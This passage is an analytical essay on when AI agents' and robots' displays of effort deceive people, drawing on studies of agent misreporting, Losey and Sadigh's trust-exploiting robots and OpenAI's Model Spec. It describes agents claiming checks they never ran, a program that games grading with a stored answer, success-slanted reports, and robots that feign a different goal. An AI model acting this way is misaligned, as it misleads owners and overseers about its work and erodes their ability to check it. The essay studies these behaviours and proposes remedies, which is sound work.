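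Another system submitted a program that contained a real search for the best answer but returned a stored answer by default, and the search never ran during grading. Fei and colleagues class this as gaming the score, and it makes the program look as if it does more work than it does. But the system had explained the setup in the program's documentation.

However, the errors lean towards success, whereas simple confusion should sometimes lead agents to report less than they achieved. All nine of Wang and colleagues' contradicted reports claimed completion, although not every error in them was flattering. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had stayed at zero in every round, when one had scored 36 and 22. But it also left out four tasks on which its chosen version had got worse. One would expect this lean from an agent that wants approval, but also from one that has merely learned to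 sound successful.

The invented catalogue is just as hard to interpret. The systems in that part of the study never saw the judge's scoring criteria, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro can't have written the false step to match them. It could still have learned during training that reports with a robustness check tend to score well, or that research papers usually have one.

An experiment could help separate these explanations by giving an agent the same finished work each time and varying only whether it expects someone to check its report. If its claims became more accurate only when it expected someone to check, that would suggest strategy rather than confusion. Researchers could also train a probe to detect whether a model's internal activity distinguishes checks it ran from checks it skipped. Boppana and colleagues used probes only to predict answers to multiple-choice questions. A successful probe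 would show that the information was present in the model, but not that the model had used it to mislead anyone.

The best remedy depends on why agents misreport their work. If they mostly lose track of what they ran, a developer could require them to link each claim to the command that supports it and the version it tested. But an agent that slants its reports to win approval might learn to supply convincing links that prove little. It would be safer to have a separate program run the final version and record the result, since that would help whatever the cause.

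## When a display of effort deceives

A report of a check that never happened is false, whatever caused it. Other displays of effort are harder to judge because nothing in them is untrue. The billing agent does run the routine tests listed in its log, and a chatbot that waits before answering makes no statement by waiting.

People can deceive through actions and through true statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the example of someone who packs a bag as if going on holiday, to catch a thief. It also covers paltering, or using a true statement to imply something false. An academic palters by booking a restaurant table as "Dr." in the hope that the staff will expect a wealthy physician.

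### With and without intent

On the traditional definition, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Many philosophers require intention, and use "mislead" for a wider group of cases that includes accidents. But Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan argued in 1977 that people can deceive unintentionally. On their definition, a person deceives someone by causing or allowing them to acquire or keep a false belief, or to lose or fail to gain a true one.

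Neither definition suits AI agents very well. The traditional one depends on what an agent believes and intends, which usually can't be determined from a record of its actions. Chisholm and Feehan's is too broad, because under it an agent deceives the owner even if it accurately reports a test result and the owner misreads it.

A functional definition falls between the two. An agent deceives observers if it systematically gives them false beliefs because those beliefs benefit the agent or its developer. That benefit can lead to the behavior through training as well as through a plan, so this kind of deception, like Lang and colleagues' deceptive inflation, doesn't require intent.

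Sometimes the intent belongs to the developer. A programmer who sets a chatbot to wait nine seconds may well intend users to think it is reasoning, even though the chatbot didn't choose to wait.

The philosopher Thomas Carson's version of the traditional definition of deception is useful for judging claims to have checked something, because it requires only that the deceiver does not believe the claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a man who has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces someone that it is. If the bridge is dangerous, he has deceived them. A model that reports that tests passed, with no information about whether they did, is in much the same position, if it makes sense to talk about a model's beliefs and intentions.

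### Five displays

| Display | Belief it tends to produce | Deception if it requires intent? | Deception on the functional definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved reach towards the blue cup | The robot is reaching for the blue cup (true) | No | No |
| Real but redundant check | The check makes the repair more likely to be right (false) | Only if someone meant to give that impression | Yes, if the agent runs the check because it wins undeserved trust |
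| Slowing down so a learner can follow | The demonstration is easier to follow (true) | No | No |
| Artificial pause before a ready answer | The chatbot is still working (false) | Yes, if the developer meant it to look like thinking | Yes, if the pause is there because it improves ratings |
| Claimed check that never happened | The agent ran the check (false) | Only if someone meant to mislead | Yes, if such claims persist because they win approval |

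The curved reach can also leave people with a false belief. Some people in the tea experiment called the legible motion "direct", though it was curved. Chisholm and Feehan would have to count that as deception. It isn't deception on the functional definition, because the benefit of the curve doesn't depend on the mistake. A person who knows that the path is bent can still find the right ingredients early.

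Slowing down for a learner is similar, since it helps even if the learner wrongly imagines that the robot is being patient.

The log of the redundant check may or may not be deceptive, depending on why the agent ran the tests. The owner can't tell from the log, but a developer could find out by training a copy of the agent with evaluators who see only the repaired code. If the copy stops running the tests, the original agent probably kept running them because of the log's effect on evaluators.

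The reason for a pause also matters. Tan and colleagues, who studied delayed chatbot answers, also discuss "positive friction", a deliberate slowdown meant to make people think before they act. They cite research in which well-framed delays helped people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice, and made them rely on it less. A developer who adds a pause for that purpose isn't trying to make the chatbot look thoughtful, although some users will still get that impression.

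### Would it still work if the observer knew why?

Intentions are hard to establish, so a test that an outsider can apply is useful. One candidate is a publicity condition, under which a display of effort is acceptable only if it would still have its intended effect on an observer who knew why the agent or its developer had made it.

A robot that curves its reach to show which cup it is reaching for doesn't need to hide its reason. If it announced the reason, people might read the path even faster. A learner who knows why a robot has slowed down can also follow it just as well.

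The claimed check fails the condition because an owner who knew that the agent had made it up to win approval would give it no weight. The artificial pause also fails if its purpose is to seem thoughtful, since few people would be impressed if they knew the chatbot already had the answer seven seconds earlier. But a pause with the message "Take a moment to form your own view first" could work well, so the condition can rule out one pause and allow another of the same length.

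A developer can also test whether a display deceives by showing it to two groups and accurately explaining its purpose to only one. If the explanation removes most of the display's effect, the effect probably depended on a false belief.

The condition works poorly for the redundant check. Suppose the billing agent writes above its log, "These tests cannot detect the billing fault. I ran them because a longer log reassures people," and the owner reads this, feels reassured anyway, and rechecks a tenth of the repairs instead of half. The display passes the condition because the agent has said nothing false and the display still works even though the owner knows the purpose of the tests.

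That seems wrong, because the tests give the owner no reason to check less. People don't always adjust their reliance to what they know, as when participants followed a robot that had just got lost. A better condition is that an observer who knew the reason would still have good grounds for responding in the same way. The labelled log fails this condition if it leads the owner to recheck less. It can pass if the owner rechecks as often as before and simply likes to see the routine tests done. Such an owner can reasonably decide that seeing them is worth losing one point of task value.

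The condition can also be too strict. A feint in football stops working once the opponent knows what it is for, but it is acceptable because both players agreed to a game that allows feints. Consent to a practice can sometimes be enough, even if the person doesn't know each time it is used. A patient might agree to let a rehabilitation robot sometimes help less than it could, without being told when.

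### Pushing a table the wrong way

A robot may get more out of a person by looking reluctant than by looking diligent. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, studied robots that have full information about a person's objective, while the person has to infer the robot's objective from its actions. In one simulation, a robot and a person have ten seconds to push a table to a goal. Each tries to minimise its own cost:

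*cost = squared error at the end + θ × squared effort*

The error measures how far the table is from the goal and how fast it is still moving. The weight θ (theta) is how much importance each side puts on saving its own effort. It averages 5 for the robot and 1 for the person. But the person initially guesses that the robot's θ is about 0.1, and so expects the robot to do far more of the pushing than it will.

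Losey and Sadigh call the simulated person "trusting" in a narrow sense. The person assumes that the robot acts as if its objective were already common knowledge, and therefore never acts to influence them. At each moment, the person:

1. predicts how hard the robot would push if the current guess about θ were right;
2. compares this with what the robot actually does;
3. adjusts the guess to reduce the difference, and chooses how hard to push.

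A robot that models how a person estimates θ can choose its pushes to influence that estimate. Losey and Sadigh's robot began by pulling the table away from the goal. The person's estimate of θ rose sharply, and they took over.

The researchers compared this robot with two others that always pushed towards the goal. One acted as if the person already knew θ, and the other assumed it could convince the person of any value of θ. The robot that pulled the table away used more effort in total than either of them, but the table ended up closer to the goal, and both the robot's overall cost and the person's cost were lower.

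Both the person and the robot could gain because the person started with such a poor guess. Someone who wrongly expects the robot to do most of the work will push too little, which leaves both worse off at the end. The robot's wrong-way pull corrected that mistake, but it also gave the false impression that the robot wasn't interested in the goal. Losey and Sadigh themselves describe the effect as misleading.

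The benefit depends on how people learn. When the simulated person ignored the robot's actions, ordinary robots could do better, because pulling the table the wrong way wasted time and effort.

### A trusting person who does worse

The same method can also leave the person worse off. In another of Losey and Sadigh's examples, a robot and a person set a table over two rounds. In each round, either can carry up to two plates, but they can't both carry at once. Each gets a point for every plate on the table at the end, whoever brought it, and loses θ times the square of the number of plates they carry in each round. The robot's θ is 0.2 and the person's is 0.25.

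With these values, the robot does better carrying two plates, because the second plate adds 3θ, or 0.6, to its effort and brings one point. The second plate is worth carrying if θ is below a third. A robot that brings only one therefore looks as if its θ is above a third, and a trusting person concludes that it finds carrying hard.

The table compares a trusting person with one who considers that the robot may be acting for effect. Both start out thinking the robot's θ is probably low.

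| | Person who allows for strategy | Trusting person |
|---|---|---|
| Plates the robot carries | 4 | 1 |
| Plates the person carries | 0 | 2 |
| Robot's score | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Person's score | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The robot gains 0.4 points by misleading the trusting person, who loses 2. There is also one plate fewer on the table.

Another difficulty with the publicity condition is that a general warning that agents may act strategically isn't enough to protect people. In this example, if people start out thinking that every θ between 0 and 1.5 is equally likely, even the person who allows for strategy carries two plates and scores only 2. That person knows that robots sometimes hold back for effect, but can't tell whether this one is. To protect people, the condition has to concern the actual reason for a particular display.

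### Ten people and a falling pole

Losey and Sadigh also tried the idea on ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to balance a simulated pole on a cart. One version of the robot helped throughout. The other began each attempt by tipping the pole over to get the person more involved. Both versions had the goal of keeping the pole upright, but the designers also wanted people to take part.

With the robot that tipped the pole, people controlled the cart for significantly more of the time, and the pole stayed upright for significantly less. They were also misled. They agreed less that the robot was trying to keep the pole upright (3.45 out of 7, down from 5.60), yet were about as confident that they understood its objective (5.05 against 5.45, not a significant difference).

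The false belief may not have made people work harder, because a pole that is falling over needs more correction whatever anyone thinks of the robot. An experiment could separate these explanations by tipping the pole equally often in both groups and telling one group why.

Losey and Sadigh suggest that such robots could be useful in rehabilitation, where machines often help too much. A patient who lets the robot move their arm gets less exercise. That is a good reason for a robot to help less, but it can do so without pretending to have a different goal. A therapist who says "I'm going to let you do more of this yourself" gets much the same result, and most patients would understand why.

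### Whether benefit to both settles the matter

A display can be open to complaint even if it leaves both sides better off. In the table simulation, the robot planned to serve its own objective, and the person's gain was a by-product. With the plates, the same kind of planning made the person worse off. A designer who wants people to benefit has to include their benefit in the robot's objective and then check that they do benefit.

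In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) argue that an agent that can model what people believe can also manipulate them in the hope of some greater good. This can happen while the agent is cooperating with people, even without malicious intent or a badly specified goal.

Neither of the other robots in the table simulation could tell the person how much weight it gave to effort. A robot that announced "I will only push lightly" might have produced most of the same gain without moving the table the wrong way first. The finding is therefore good evidence that correcting the person's guess is valuable, but it doesn't show that the robot needs to mislead anyone.

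Some designers defend deception itself. In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) argue that designers should have principles for using benevolent deception, which they define as deception "aimed at benefitting the user as well as the developer". They say that deception is common in computing research and practice, but that its stigma has led researchers to study only how to get rid of it. The industrial designer Dieter Rams, by contrast, held that good design is honest. Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* quotes his guideline that a product should not manipulate people "with promises that cannot be kept".

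One of their examples is the telephone system of the 1960s. According to Gizmodo, when the equipment made a mistake, engineers let it connect the call to a wrong number instead of cutting the caller off or playing an error message. Most callers assumed they had misdialled, so they hung up and tried again.

The defence is that callers got what they needed with little fuss. They had to redial either way, and an error message might have worried them without helping. That part of the design passes the publicity condition, because a caller who knew about the fault would still redial. But the company also kept its reputation for never making mistakes, which depended on callers not knowing about the fault. Callers blamed themselves, strangers answered calls that weren't for them, and nobody could complain about a fault they didn't know existed. Adar and colleagues' definition allows this as long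 as the caller benefits too. It doesn't cover how the benefits should be divided, or whether an honest design could have provided the caller's share.

### Robots that people feel committed to

Powell and Michael, in *Feeling committed to a robot*, argue for robots that make people feel committed and so more willing to keep working with them. They distinguish this feeling from trust. A person who trusts a robot expects it to do its part but may still get bored and leave, whereas a person who feels committed is motivated to do their own part. People can feel committed without having promised anything or even believing they have an obligation.

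Powell and Michael think this would help most when a robot does badly or does too well. In one of their hypothetical examples, a shop robot goes to the wrong part of a shelf for a sweater and has to search again. A customer who felt committed to the robot might wait. In the other, cruise control works so well that the driver starts to daydream. If she felt committed to the task she shared with it, she might stay alert enough to brake for a child in the road.

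They propose visible effort as one of the signals, citing experiments in which people persisted longer after a partner seemed to work hard, including the staged one with iCub. They also suggest that a robot could show commitment by taking a less efficient path that makes its goal clearer. That would give the curved reach a second purpose. If a robot kept curving just to look committed after the person already knew which cup it was reaching for, the curve would no longer help the person identify the cup.

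Claire is the better case for Powell and Michael's proposal, since staying alert is in her own interest. In their story, Jack can already see where the sweaters are. A robot that persuaded him to wait by looking busy would take up his time to protect the shop's reputation. It could instead say that it had lost track of the sweaters and ask him to point them out.

Powell and Michael acknowledge that committed people might act against their own best interests. They infer this from research in which people were more willing to throw books into a rubbish bin at a robot's request when the robot was physically present than when it appeared remotely. They warn that this could be especially serious in military or rescue work, where people might endanger themselves or others for the sake of a robot.

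### Consent, trust and escalation

The objection from autonomy applies even when deception harms no one, because a person who makes a decision based on a false belief that someone else arranged hasn't really decided on their own terms. A guideline on machines that respond to or express emotion, *When, if ever, and under which circumstances, is deception performed by affective systems acceptable?*, contrasts Kantian ethics, which never permits lying, with utilitarian views that permit deception if it increases overall happiness. It then raises the question of whether the lack of consent should limit where designers can use deception.

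Consent can answer part of this objection, as when a patient agrees to a robot that sometimes holds back. Jack and the telephone callers never had that choice, and asking them would have spoiled the effect. If asking for consent would ruin a display, that is fairly strong evidence that users would object to it.

Some people would probably be glad of a small deception if they learned about it later, and a defender might argue that many would. But designers aren't neutral judges of this, because they benefit from the deception too, and users who never find out can't correct them.

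A deception that hides mistakes can miscalibrate people's trust in a system, because it hides information they need to decide how far to rely on it. The harm may be trivial for one wrong number, but it is larger for an owner who checks fewer repairs after seeing a redundant test.

Deceptive displays may also escalate. Tan and colleagues cite research suggesting that once people are used to a certain response time, an unexpectedly fast or slow answer can reduce their confidence. If users are used to a chatbot pausing for nine seconds, an equally good answer after two seconds might therefore seem careless. The chatbot's developer would have a reason to keep the pause, and competitors would have a reason to add one.

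The table simulation suggests another way displays of effort could become deceptive. The robot spent a larger share of its effort pulling the table the wrong way when the simulated person learned more slowly from its actions. If real people became less responsive to displays of effort or reluctance, an agent that planned like this robot would have a reason to exaggerate them. This is a guess about people based on a simulation, but people do stop responding to a signal once it takes little effort to produce, as happened with job applicants' tailored proposals.

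### What OpenAI's rules imply

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company intends its models to behave. Under the heading "Do not lie", the October 2025 version says that, by default, a model should not mislead people. This rules out intentionally false statements, including white lies, and "lying by omission", which means deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding.

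A true statement can break these rules. In one example, a developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model is supposed to say that it can't answer in miles before giving the distance in kilometres. Giving the correct figure without comment counts as misleading the user.

The rules cover actions too. A model should be forthright about its "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions", especially those a reasonable user might find surprising or important. Unless explicitly instructed to, it must not covertly pursue goals in a way that materially affects its choice of tools, its content or its patterns of interaction.

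Of the five displays, these rules clearly allow the curved reach and the slower demonstration. They forbid deliberately claiming to have run a check that never happened. If the model made the claim by mistake, it hasn't lied, but OpenAI still ranks a confident wrong answer last, below a hedged wrong answer or no answer.

Running the redundant check is allowed in itself. But if the agent deliberately didn't mention that the tests couldn't detect the billing fault, it would probably be lying by omission, since an owner who knew this would see the log differently. A model that delayed its response to seem thoughtful would be covertly shaping the interaction. If a programmer added the same delay to the app, the model would have done nothing, and rules about the model's behaviour wouldn't clearly apply.

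An observer can rely on these rules only to a limited extent, partly because they mostly concern what a model does intentionally. A model that learned to run impressive but useless tests because evaluators liked them might do so without any intent, and someone applying the wording strictly could find no violation. The functional definition would still cover this case.

A developer who builds a product on the model can also override the honesty default with explicit instructions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells a bot called Fred to deny knowing that it runs on GPT-4, and the model is supposed to comply. OpenAI notes that using a model to mislead people may break its usage policies, but those policies apply to the company, not the bot. A business could in principle tell its agent to overstate how much it checked, and the customer reading the report wouldn't know.

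In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the document (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). The section seems to apply to an agent that overstates what its tests can detect.

The 2025 version also recommends that a model summarise the key points first when a full account of its actions' side effects would be long. The model should offer a more detailed audit trail on request, so that the user stays in control without being overwhelmed. This suggests that the billing agent should write a few lines on what it changed, what else the change might affect and which tests could have caught a mistake, and make the full log available to an owner who wants it.
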